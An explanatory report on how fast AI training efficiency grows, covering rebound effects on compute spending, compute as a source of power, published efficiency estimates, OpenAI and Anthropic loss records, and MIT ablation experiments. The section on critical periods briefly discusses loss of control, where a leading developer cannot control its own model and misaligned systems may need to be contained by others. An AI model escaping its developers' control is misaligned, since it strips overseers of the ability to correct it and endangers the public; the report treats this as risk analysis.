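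Other resources show that a strong rebound isn't inevitable. More efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, while more fuel-efficient cars have tended to reduce spending on fuel. For AI, Epoch AI argues that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how readily buyers replace other things, including human labour, with AI when AI becomes relatively cheaper. In the standard model with a constant σ:

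spending on AI / spending on everything else ∝ (relative price of AI)^(1 − σ)

If the price falls tenfold and σ is 1.5, relative spending on AI roughly triples. If σ is 1, it stays the same, and if σ is 0.5, it falls by about two thirds. Higher efficiency therefore raises AI's share of spending only if σ is greater than 1.

The history of computing shows that σ can change. The cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US GDP in 2000, then declined as a share of GDP, perhaps because most buyers already had what they needed. Epoch AI expects spending on AI to avoid a similar decline if AI can replace workers across the economy. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, so AI could displace far more spending than personal computers could.

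So far, spending on AI chips has risen steeply while methods have improved. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, expects the largest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or about 2% of US GDP. Greater efficiency therefore does not always reduce spending. But it may not have caused the rise, since companies might have spent as much, or more, if methods had not improved.

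Direct evidence on buyers gives the rebound argument only weak support. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used records from two services that sell access to language models. They estimated short-run price elasticities just above one and concluded that the scope for a Jevons effect was limited. At an elasticity of 1.1, for example, halving the price slightly more than doubles use but raises spending by only 7%. Firms take time to find new uses for cheap AI, so the long-run response could be stronger. The estimates also leave out what developers spend on training to stay ahead of each other.

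Chip manufacturing capacity also limits the rebound. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), chip production now limits how fast AI computing can grow, and new factories take years to build. In the short run, extra demand therefore raises chip prices. CNAS warns that this could price out researchers. Small developers would also lose some of what they had gained from the access effect.

If the rebound is strong, unexpectedly large efficiency gains lead to unexpectedly large growth in computing power a few years later. A forecaster should then include some of the dangers of large chip stocks when estimating the risk from efficiency gains. Some methods are more likely to lead to this growth than others. Epoch AI expects the main innovations in DeepSeek's V3 to keep improving performance in even larger runs, which gives leading developers a reason to buy more chips. Distillation mostly makes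 existing capabilities cheaper, so it has a strong access effect and little performance effect.

### When a lead gives others time to prepare

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz expect this period will usually be short. They want leading developers to test their models for such capabilities and warn governments, which could then prepare defences or delay the spread.

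Whether that works depends partly on how fast efficiency grows. If a defence takes three years to build and install, then in the leader-follower example it is ready more than a year before the follower gains the capability when efficiency grows threefold a year, but a year too late when efficiency grows tenfold. The critical period starts when the leader's model gains the capability, which the developer may not notice immediately. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after many people have access to the model. If the leader publishes the model's parameters or a thief copies them, the critical period ends at once.

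Computer security is the most hopeful case. A leader's model can search for vulnerabilities before weaker models find them, and the software's owners can then repair them, though a repair protects only the people who install it. The leader's chips also help, because the leader can run many copies of a defensive model even when its rivals' models are nearly as good.

In other fields, attackers may have such a large advantage that defenders can't stop them even with a better model. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts protein behaviour, which may be unable to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. In such cases, they suggest that suppliers control or screen physical inputs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA, which is possible even when the knowledge is widely available. If that fails too, governments may have to restrict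 the spread of the capability itself. Tucker and colleagues argued more generally in 2020 that wider access to AI strengthens defenders as well as attackers, so its net effect on misuse varies from field to field.

This reasoning applies poorly to loss of control. If the leader cannot control its own model, being first does not protect it, and it cannot rely on that model for defence. If the leader recognises the danger and stops, efficiency keeps improving elsewhere. In the example, the follower could build the same model 4.2 years later, or 2 years later at the faster rate. A pause by the leader alone therefore postpones the danger and gives safety researchers that long to solve the problem.

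There is also disagreement about what happens after the capability has spread. Fogelson and colleagues point out that every additional developer adds to the danger if one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe. But if well-behaved systems can jointly contain a bad one, having many of them may be safer than having a few.

### Compute as a source of power

The case for fearing compute-driven progress more than algorithmic progress begins with the fact that the owner of a large cluster can run many copies of a finished model. If those copies do the work of engineers, analysts or soldiers, the owner has a workforce that won't resign and can enlarge it by buying more chips. A ruler with such a workforce would depend less on officials and troops who might refuse an order.

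*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has about nine times China's AI compute. One leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, but this may make its research only about 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5), because researchers cannot speed up every project by running more of it in parallel. The number of AI workers grows in direct proportion to compute, so the US would have about nine times as many as China even if both countries' models were equally good.

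The difference could be even larger. If China used half its compute for research and US laboratories together used the same absolute amount, the US would have 8.5 units left for deployment against China's 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. The ratio would be lower if several US laboratories each used as much compute for research as China did.

Other estimates of the national advantage are somewhat smaller. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) puts it at about seven to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of a little over six to one. It argued that the gap affects how widely each country can use AI more than it affects the quality of its best model.

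Parrack finds the ratio reassuring because it would let the US slow down research for the sake of safety without losing its position. But the same arithmetic applies to any owner of chips, including a company that wants to escape regulation or a president who wants to stay in office. People who worry about concentrated power can accept all of Parrack's figures and reach a more pessimistic conclusion.

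One reply is that national totals exaggerate the advantage. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the advantage depends on how much compute a country can concentrate in one project, and that China had enough chips to match the largest US training runs of the time. If four US laboratories shared their country's chips equally while China pooled all its chips, each US laboratory would have only 2.25 times China's compute and, by the square-root rule, would do research 1.5 times as fast. This weakens the claim about research more than the claim about workers, since total compute still limits how many workers a country can run.

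tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, raise a different difficulty. Chinese developers also benefit from smuggled chips, espionage and distillation from US models, so their progress depends partly on what the leader does. Distillation and theft can erode a lead in models, but copying a model does not supply the chips to run it nine times over.

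Anthropic accepts that compute confers power and argues that democracies should therefore hold it. In one of its scenarios for 2028, the US tightens export controls, keeps its compute advantage and has a better chance of engaging China on safety, while democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, the US fails to act and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic competes with those companies, which is a reason to treat its argument with care but does not refute it. The argument also addresses rivalry between states more than abuse of power within a state.

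Efficiency gains would not necessarily spread power more evenly. Suppose each chip can run one AI worker, and a new method lets it run ten. An owner of 100 chips goes from 100 workers to 1,000, and an owner of one chip goes from one worker to ten. The ratio stays at 100 to 1, while the difference grows from 99 workers to 990. Small owners gain relative to large ones only where ten workers can do something important that one could not, or where the hundredth worker adds much less than the tenth.

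Strict controls on chips could also concentrate power, because of how much the authorities would have to supervise. Chips are harder to control without surveillance than uranium, to which some people compare them. The authorities can control uranium without watching the people who use the electricity it produces, but chips are themselves general-purpose, and critics of strict controls argue that there is no known way to detect only the dangerous calculations while leaving all others private. If they are right, an agency with full control over chips would have to look into much of what companies and citizens do with them, and could cut off those it disliked. A government already weakening its democracy could use such an agency to make its rule permanent.

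Milder controls carry less of this risk. Pilz and colleagues propose that large cloud providers check who their customers are and watch for suspicious activity, which affects far fewer people than supervising every chip. But as methods improve, a dangerous training run will need fewer and fewer chips, and a government determined to prevent it would eventually have to supervise universities and ordinary businesses as well as a few giant data centres. More efficient algorithms could therefore concentrate power too, if governments respond by extending control to ever smaller clusters.

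## Estimates from the records of past and current models

How long a follower waits for the leader's capabilities depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. The waits of 4.2 years and 2 years in the earlier example assumed that efficiency grows threefold and tenfold a year, and researchers have published estimates well outside that range. They base these estimates mainly on existing models, and for each one they need a release date, a measure of capability and an estimate of training compute. Training compute is often hard to estimate because developers now publish little about their largest runs.

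### Two ways to infer efficiency

The simpler method follows a fixed score over time. A researcher picks a level of performance, finds the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and works out how fast that minimum fell. If the minimum was C₁ at time t₁ and C₂ at a later time t₂, with time in years, the yearly growth in efficiency is:

g = (C₁ / C₂)^(1 / (t₂ − t₁))

For example, if the model that scored 50 with the least compute used 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and 4 × 10²² FLOP in 2024, the requirement fell 25-fold in two years, so g is 5.

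Few models have exactly the same score, so researchers compare models within a narrow band of scores, and even then they often have only a handful to fit a line through. Epoch AI gives an example of how misleading an estimate from so few models can be. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two models performed about equally well, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be about 240 million-fold (5¹²). That figure reflects a difference between two companies more than the progress of research.

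The second method fits one formula to all the models at once. In a simple version:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + d × (years)

Here b is the number of points that ten times more compute adds at any given date, and d is the number of points that a year of better methods adds at any given amount of compute. A year of better methods is then worth as much as multiplying compute by:

g = 10^(d / b)

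If b is 15 points and d is 7.5, g is about 3.2. The published models are more complex, and some predict loss instead of a score, but they also estimate how much extra compute would have produced the improvement that came with time.

This method uses more of the data, but it depends on having the right formula. It also makes b and d hard to separate, because compute has risen over time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best models' scores on its capability index rise by 16.6 points a year. Suppose training compute grew fourfold a year over the same period, which matches the six-month doubling time that Sastry and colleagues reported for earlier years. The efficiency estimate then depends on how many points a tenfold rise in compute adds.

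| Points from ten times the compute | Points a year from compute | Points a year left for better methods | Implied efficiency growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 | 10.6 | 11× a year |
| 15 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 3.2× a year |
| 20 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 1.7× a year |

All three rows fit the trend among the best models equally well. Choosing between them requires models from the same date that use the same methods but different amounts of compute, and historical records contain few of these. As Epoch AI points out, nobody knows how good GPT-4 would have been if OpenAI had trained it with ten times the compute and the techniques of the time.

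### From image classifiers to language models

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the fixed-score method to image classifiers. They started from AlexNet, whose success in 2012 helped set off the current wave of AI research. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet's accuracy on the ImageNet photographs with 44 times less compute. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew 1.7× a year. AlexNet was far behind the best classifiers by then, so this figure mainly measures how fast the compute needed for an old capability fell (the access effect) and is less informative about how much new methods helped the leaders.

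In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to results on the same photographs. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. They found that better algorithms had contributed roughly as much to progress as more compute.

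In 2024, Ho and colleagues studied language models, using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which means that efficiency grew just under 3× a year. Their original interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to growth of 1.8× to 5.3× a year. A later calculation with updated data gave the same central estimate but a wider interval of 1.5× to 64× a year.

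The rise in estimated yearly rates from 1.7× to 2.5× to 3× is poor evidence that research sped up, because the three papers studied different tasks with different methods, and the intervals of the last two estimates overlap.

Epoch AI's 2026 literature review covers three newer estimates, by Scher (2025), Ho and colleagues (2025), and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). These use broader measures of capability and include some gains from post-training (everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning).

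| Estimate | Subject | Efficiency growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown 2020 | Image classifiers | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu 2022 | Image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Ho and colleagues 2024 | Language models, pretraining only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Scher 2025 | Language models, mostly pretraining | 16× (best guess 20×) | 2× to 200× |
| Ho and colleagues 2025 | Language models, mostly pretraining | 6× | 2× to 50× |
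| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker 2025 | Language models, mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |

Much of the spread comes from how researchers choose to analyse the data. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues gives 6×, 10× or 20× a year under three approaches. The range of 1.1× to 300× mentioned earlier also includes the error bars.

Epoch AI's own best guess, which it describes as informal, is about 10× a year counting all training compute, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Across that range, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute would take between 1.2 and 6.6 years to match what the leader can do today.

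The review still finds a decent case for growth of several-fold a year, partly because methods with different weaknesses are all consistent with it. A simple comparison also supports it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Older GPT models show roughly how much extra compute that improvement would once have required, which implies growth of 2× to 5× a year. Compounded over five years, that range widens to between about 30-fold and 3,000-fold.

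A rate of 10× a year is harder to reconcile with the changes researchers made. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods would be about a million times more efficient. The two designs differ in several ways, but Epoch AI doubts that those differences could account for a factor of a million. Better training data and methods whose benefits grow with scale may explain much of the rest. Researchers have begun to test this with controlled experiments.

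### Why the estimates may be wrong

One of the statistical estimates in Epoch AI's review assumes that efficiency grows exponentially and is the same at every laboratory on any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that laboratories differ in the quality of their methods and data, which could make the estimate much too high or too low. Growth might be as much as nine times slower than the model implies. An estimate of 3× a year would then fall to about 1.13× a year, or a threefold gain every nine years. Epoch AI accepts that the objection may be devastating.

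Differences in efficiency between laboratories can inflate estimates of progress. In a hypothetical case, an average laboratory reaches some score with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, and an excellent laboratory reaches it with 10²³ FLOP the next year. Comparing only these two results gives a tenfold efficiency gain in one year. But if the excellent laboratory could already have reached the score with 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2023, its methods improved only twofold. The remaining factor of five is the gap that already existed between the two laboratories in 2023.

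The estimate of efficiency growth can also be too low. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the formula attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

Post-training is another gap in these estimates. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that individual post-training methods usually improved performance as much as 5 to 30 times more compute would. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to about 10 times more compute on some science and mathematics tests. Nobody can turn such figures into a reliable yearly rate, because developers publish too little about how much compute they use after pretraining. Anthropic has informally estimated a rate of 3× a year for post-training, but gave no reasoning to support the figure.

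Developers can also train models to do well on the tests that researchers use to measure progress. A model may then need less compute to reach a given score but almost as much as before to do useful work. Epoch AI thinks this is a reason to lower the estimates, but only a little, because models can apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

The choice of measure can matter more than any of these corrections. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss, so a researcher who compared them by loss would find almost no progress. But o3 scores 22 points higher on a capability scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that ten times the effective compute is worth 15 points, which would make o3's advantage equivalent to about 30 times the effective compute.

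### Dividing one year's progress

A good estimate of total progress does not show how much came from better algorithms and how much from more computing power. Suppose a company's results show that its effective compute grew twelvefold in a year. This is realistic, since a gain of 16.6 index points a year would mean about thirteenfold growth if each tenfold rise adds 15 points. Because E = A × C, dividing the twelvefold growth by the growth in compute gives the growth in efficiency.

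| Growth in effective compute | Growth in compute | Implied growth in efficiency | Efficiency's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12× | 4× | 3× | 44% |
| 12× | 1.2× | 10× | 93% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale, so that two equal factors get equal credit. The same twelvefold improvement comes mostly from compute in one case and almost entirely from efficiency in the other. Any error in the compute figure causes an error of the same factor in the efficiency figure. If outsiders think compute grew fourfold but could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, efficiency could have grown by anywhere from 1.5× to 6×.

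The source of a surprise can also differ from the source of most of the progress. Forecasters who expected compute to double and efficiency to triple would have expected effective compute to rise sixfold. In the first row of the table, efficiency grew as they expected, so compute caused the whole surprise, although 44% of the progress came from efficiency. In the second row, compute grew less than they expected, and efficiency more than made up for the shortfall.

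This division treats the two factors as independent, which they may not be. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a method that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but by 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that had always used this method would appear to have improved its algorithms when it had only trained a larger model.

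### OpenAI's loss record

The loss figures that Pachocki published in November 2026 avoid some of these problems. They cover 13 OpenAI models, so differences between laboratories don't affect them. They also measure every model on the same code, which OpenAI took from its own codebase and had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

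Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

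How much growth in effective compute a fall in loss implies depends on the floor, the part of the loss that no model could ever remove. Loss falling seven times faster therefore does not mean that effective compute grew seven times faster, and the floor for this body of code cannot be determined from OpenAI's figures. The table below uses invented floors to convert the fall from 0.91 to 0.76, applying the rule from Gundlach and colleagues that a hundredfold rise in effective compute halves the removable part of the loss.

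| Loss that no model can remove | Removable loss at 0.91 | Removable loss at 0.76 | Implied growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 6.5× |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 21× |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 81× |

The same formula does make the acceleration more surprising. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the removable loss shrinks by the same fraction every year, so each year's fall should be smaller than the last. OpenAI's loss fell faster instead, so either effective compute began growing faster, an earlier obstacle had kept loss high, or the measurements are flawed.

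Mowshowitz favours the first of these explanations and takes the figures as further evidence that progress is accelerating. If that is right, OpenAI's researchers have started to find improvements faster, perhaps with the help of AI, and there is no obvious reason for them to slow down. Pachocki has raised the possibility of many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession, as early as 2027.

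The commenter gw attributes the break in METR's chart to research that piled up during a two-year stall in pretraining, and thinks METR should have made this the default explanation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud's date closely matches the break. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the model behind the latest results. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to train a larger model on chips it already had.

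If gw is right, neither of METR's two slopes is a good measure of how fast research was moving. The first is too low because finished research had not yet reached a model, and the second is too high because several years of research reached models together. The fitted lines fall by an average of about 0.05 a year over the four years from late 2022, less than a third of the recent rate. The fall would also slow once the backlog of finished research ran out, unless OpenAI kept enlarging its runs or research had in fact sped up.

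GPT-4.5 makes the break in 2026 look less sudden. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could therefore already reach a lower loss by building a bigger model, but it did not do so for its next several models. A trend across release dates partly reflects which sizes of model a company chose to sell.

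### Whether the break is an artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, so peculiarities of a few files could affect the results. Since every model was tested on the same files, some of that error should cancel out when comparing models, unless those files happen to suit newer models better.

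A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also distort the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same tokenizer, GPT-4o introduced a new one, and it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the switch. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a piece of code into 100 tokens, and GPT-4 predicts them with an average loss of 0.91, for a total loss of 91. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 90 longer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well would have an average loss of 91 / 90, or about 1.01, and would look much worse than GPT-4.

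An uncorrected tokenizer switch in 2024 would have hidden some progress that year, making the early part of the curve too flat. If it hid a fall in loss of 0.1, spreading that fall over the roughly three years before the break would raise the earlier rate to about 0.05 a year and reduce METR's ratio from seven to roughly three. That switch could not by itself explain why loss fell so much in 2026, though a second switch by OpenAI could.

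Ord also objected to using code as the test, because developers have been training recent models more heavily on code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from decisions such as how much code to include in the training mix. A model trained on more code could do much better on OpenAI's test and only a little better at everything else.

Ivanov's analysis of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, is partly reassuring on this point. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a mix of other material, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and the choice among them made little difference to how well loss and release date predicted capability. But OpenAI's closed models could differ from open-weight ones, and a correlation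 across many models does not rule out a distortion in a few recent ones.

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so even perfect measurements would not show how much of the improvement came from efficiency and how much from compute. Raschka wants to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP.

### Why capability scores can miss the break

If better pretraining makes models more capable, a sudden fall in pretraining loss should also show up in tests of what they can do. METR found no break at that time in Epoch AI's capability index or in its own, the METR Capability Index. Techkoll reports that Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December 2026: models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for instance to reason step by step before answering. This skill raises benchmark scores because benchmarks let a model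 write at length, but pretraining loss does not measure it. At OpenAI, the balance between improvements in pretraining and in the use of long outputs has changed over time.

To illustrate with invented numbers, better pretraining might add 3 points a year to a capability score in 2024 and 2025, while better use of output tokens adds 12. In 2026, pretraining might add 10 points and better use of output tokens 5. The score would rise by 15 points every year, so its trend would stay the same even though the contribution of pretraining had more than tripled. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes receive less review than its reports.

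Ivanov's data suggest that a large part of progress is not reflected in loss. The sample was 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. At 15 points for each tenfold rise in effective compute, 6.9 points a year is equivalent to nearly tripling effective compute every year with no fall in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models. The answer matters for proposals to slow AI development by limiting loss.

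### Anthropic's record

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026, in Kaplan's article. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR attributes part of this difference to earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's account, since a company that never stalled would have no backlog to release, but it is also compatible with faster research at both companies. The two curves use different test data, so comparing them doesn't establish which company has the lower loss.

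Capability scores suggest an earlier change at Anthropic. METR estimated that progress on AECI, a version of the capability index for Anthropic's models, had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup, but had no decisive evidence and considered the estimate very uncertain.

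In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum commenter dprkay (2026) quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR had seen company data that it could not publish. Taken at face value, this means the unexpected acceleration came from efficiency gains.

dprkay found that the data also fit a different story. Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, called Mythos, and the scores are consistent with a one-time jump at that point followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. METR's statement might rule out only a faster rate of compute growth, and leave room for one model that used much more compute than its predecessor. On the other hand, if Mythos was on the usual compute trend, the smaller models released around the same time must have been well below it. dprkay also notes that Anthropic could have improved those smaller models by distilling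 Mythos, that the company was hiring more researchers, and that the error bars are wide enough for the whole change to be noise.

Reinforcement learning is another possible explanation. In late 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend had roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. If AI assistance with research had added a second acceleration, one might expect some company to have sped up twice. Each sped up only once, which could mean that Anthropic began large-scale training of reasoning models later.

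Another Epoch AI analysis gives this idea some support. Three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception used WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. If so, the acceleration on the other three measures depended partly on what developers chose to train for.

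Training reasoning models at scale is hard to classify as a gain in efficiency or in compute, because the method was new but developers also spent a growing share of their compute on it. Kaplan notes that reinforcement learning barely changes loss, so a loss curve would not show this progress, however it is classified.

### What these records reveal about a surprise

In the earlier example, the risk was 15% if the source of faster progress was unknown, 18% if it was efficiency and 12% if it was compute. If both sources were equally likely to produce a curve like OpenAI's, seeing the curve leaves the estimate at 15%, however steeply the curve falls. METR's statement about Anthropic's compute is better evidence of the source. A forecaster who reads it and becomes 90% confident that the source is efficiency would raise the estimate to 17.4%.

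"Efficiency" in such a statement covers every source of progress other than growth in training compute. It includes a new algorithm that a rival could copy in a week, a larger research staff, and training data that took a company years to collect. Others can acquire these at very different speeds, so a forecaster worried about misuse by many actors would need to know which of them produced the gain.

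Companies can also use compute to improve efficiency. dprkay cites OpenAI figures in which the top tenth of researchers by usage each used at least about $7,500 worth of AI output a day by August 2026, roughly double the amount five weeks earlier. The compute that runs AI research assistants does not count towards the training compute of the model they help to improve. If the assistants helped researchers find a better method, the records would show an efficiency gain, even though the company might not have found the method without that compute. If companies published training FLOP beside every loss figure, outsiders could divide each model's progress between A and C. To tell what made A grow, they would also need to know how much compute the company had used for research.

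## Controlled experiments on where efficiency gains come from

Historical records also contain too little data to show whether a better method improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which derives efficiency growth from benchmark scores, assumes in its main estimate that it does. Researchers can test this by training one model with an improvement and another without it, keeping everything else the same, and repeating the comparison at several scales.

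A group at MIT ran the most detailed tests of this kind. They published the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* in November 2025 and have since revised many of the paper's figures. Ho and colleagues' work had implied that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The MIT group tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

### Small changes that do not multiply

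The group took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, undid one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals inside the network before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A better rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67× |
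| A newer way of encoding word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05× |

Multiplying such figures exaggerates their combined effect. The MIT group also built a "retro" transformer that lacked four modern components. Multiplying the results of the separate tests gave the modern design a predicted gain of 3.55× over the retro one, but the actual gain was 1.33×. The group compares the separate tests to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine may run worse there than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test can exaggerate the modern engine's value.

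The size of the shortfall in the combined gain is uncertain. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted across several model sizes, while a direct comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7×. Neither figure is large enough to explain a factor of 22,000.

### The transformer's growing advantage

The group then looked for improvements that become more valuable as training runs grow. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The last two rows of the table extrapolate the fitted curves to much larger runs than the group carried out.

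| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9× | Experiment |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29× | Experiment |
| Typical compute of notable models in 2017 | about 77× | Extrapolation |
| Typical compute of notable models in 2023 | 352× | Extrapolation, for an early transformer |

The gain grows because the two designs have loss curves with different slopes. For each design, the part of the loss that training can remove follows a power law:

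L − L₀ = k / C^α

A larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two designs' losses equal shows how much more compute the old one needs:

C_old / C_new ∝ C_new^(α_new / α_old − 1)

If α were 0.08 for the old design and 0.10 for the new one (invented figures), the exponent on the right would be 0.25, and each tenfold rise in compute would multiply the new design's advantage by about 1.8. When two methods have the same α, the exponent is zero and the gain stays constant as compute grows. The group found roughly this for the modern and retro transformers, and for the two rules for adjusting parameters.

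The other scale-dependent change was new advice on how to allocate compute. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with 100 times more compute has to decide how much to enlarge the model and how much text to add. Scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 implied about 29 times more parameters and 3.5 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that both should grow by the same factor, in this case ten, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Following the older advice wasted little compute at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested but more in larger runs.

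The MIT group estimated that this switch produced a 3.7× gain at 2023 levels of compute. They calculated the figure from the two scaling laws, without an experiment, and assumed that developers had followed first one law and then the other. For many models, nobody outside the company that built them knows whether this is true.

### Progress with compute held fixed

The transformer's 352× gain and Chinchilla's 3.7× gain multiply to about 1,300×. Smaller changes bring the total gain over an LSTM to 3,360× for 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1× a year. The transformer and Chinchilla gains, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured logarithmically. The total is very sensitive to the assumptions, and the group's alternative estimates range from 485× to 35,860×. In small training runs, the group could account for a gain of less than 100×, even after adding estimates from other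 research for improvements it did not test.

Other writers often quote larger totals from the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which gave 6,930× for the same years. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, still has that number. The first version also estimated a gain of 21,400× for 2017 to 2025, which is not in the current version. Forethought used that estimate to compare actual progress with a world in which training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

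| | Efficiency gain, 2017 to 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows as it did historically | 21,400× | about 7 months |
| Compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155× | about 13 months |

On these figures, methods would have improved about half as fast on a logarithmic scale if training runs had not grown. Almost all of the 155× gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so someone who already had the transformer and stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have seen much slower progress than a 13-month doubling time suggests.

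The fixed-compute figure is doubtful. Elsewhere, the first version of the MIT paper estimated only about a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which over eight years would be a doubling every 22 months. That gain is also smaller than the 32-fold gain the paper attributes to a decade of better chips, so small developers may have gained more from cheaper hardware than from better methods.

### Mixture-of-experts models

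The largest gain that the MIT group treated as constant was 2×, from mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, so they can have far more parameters without using more compute per token. The group took the 2× figure from earlier research and did not test the design itself, because it is hard to train at small scale.

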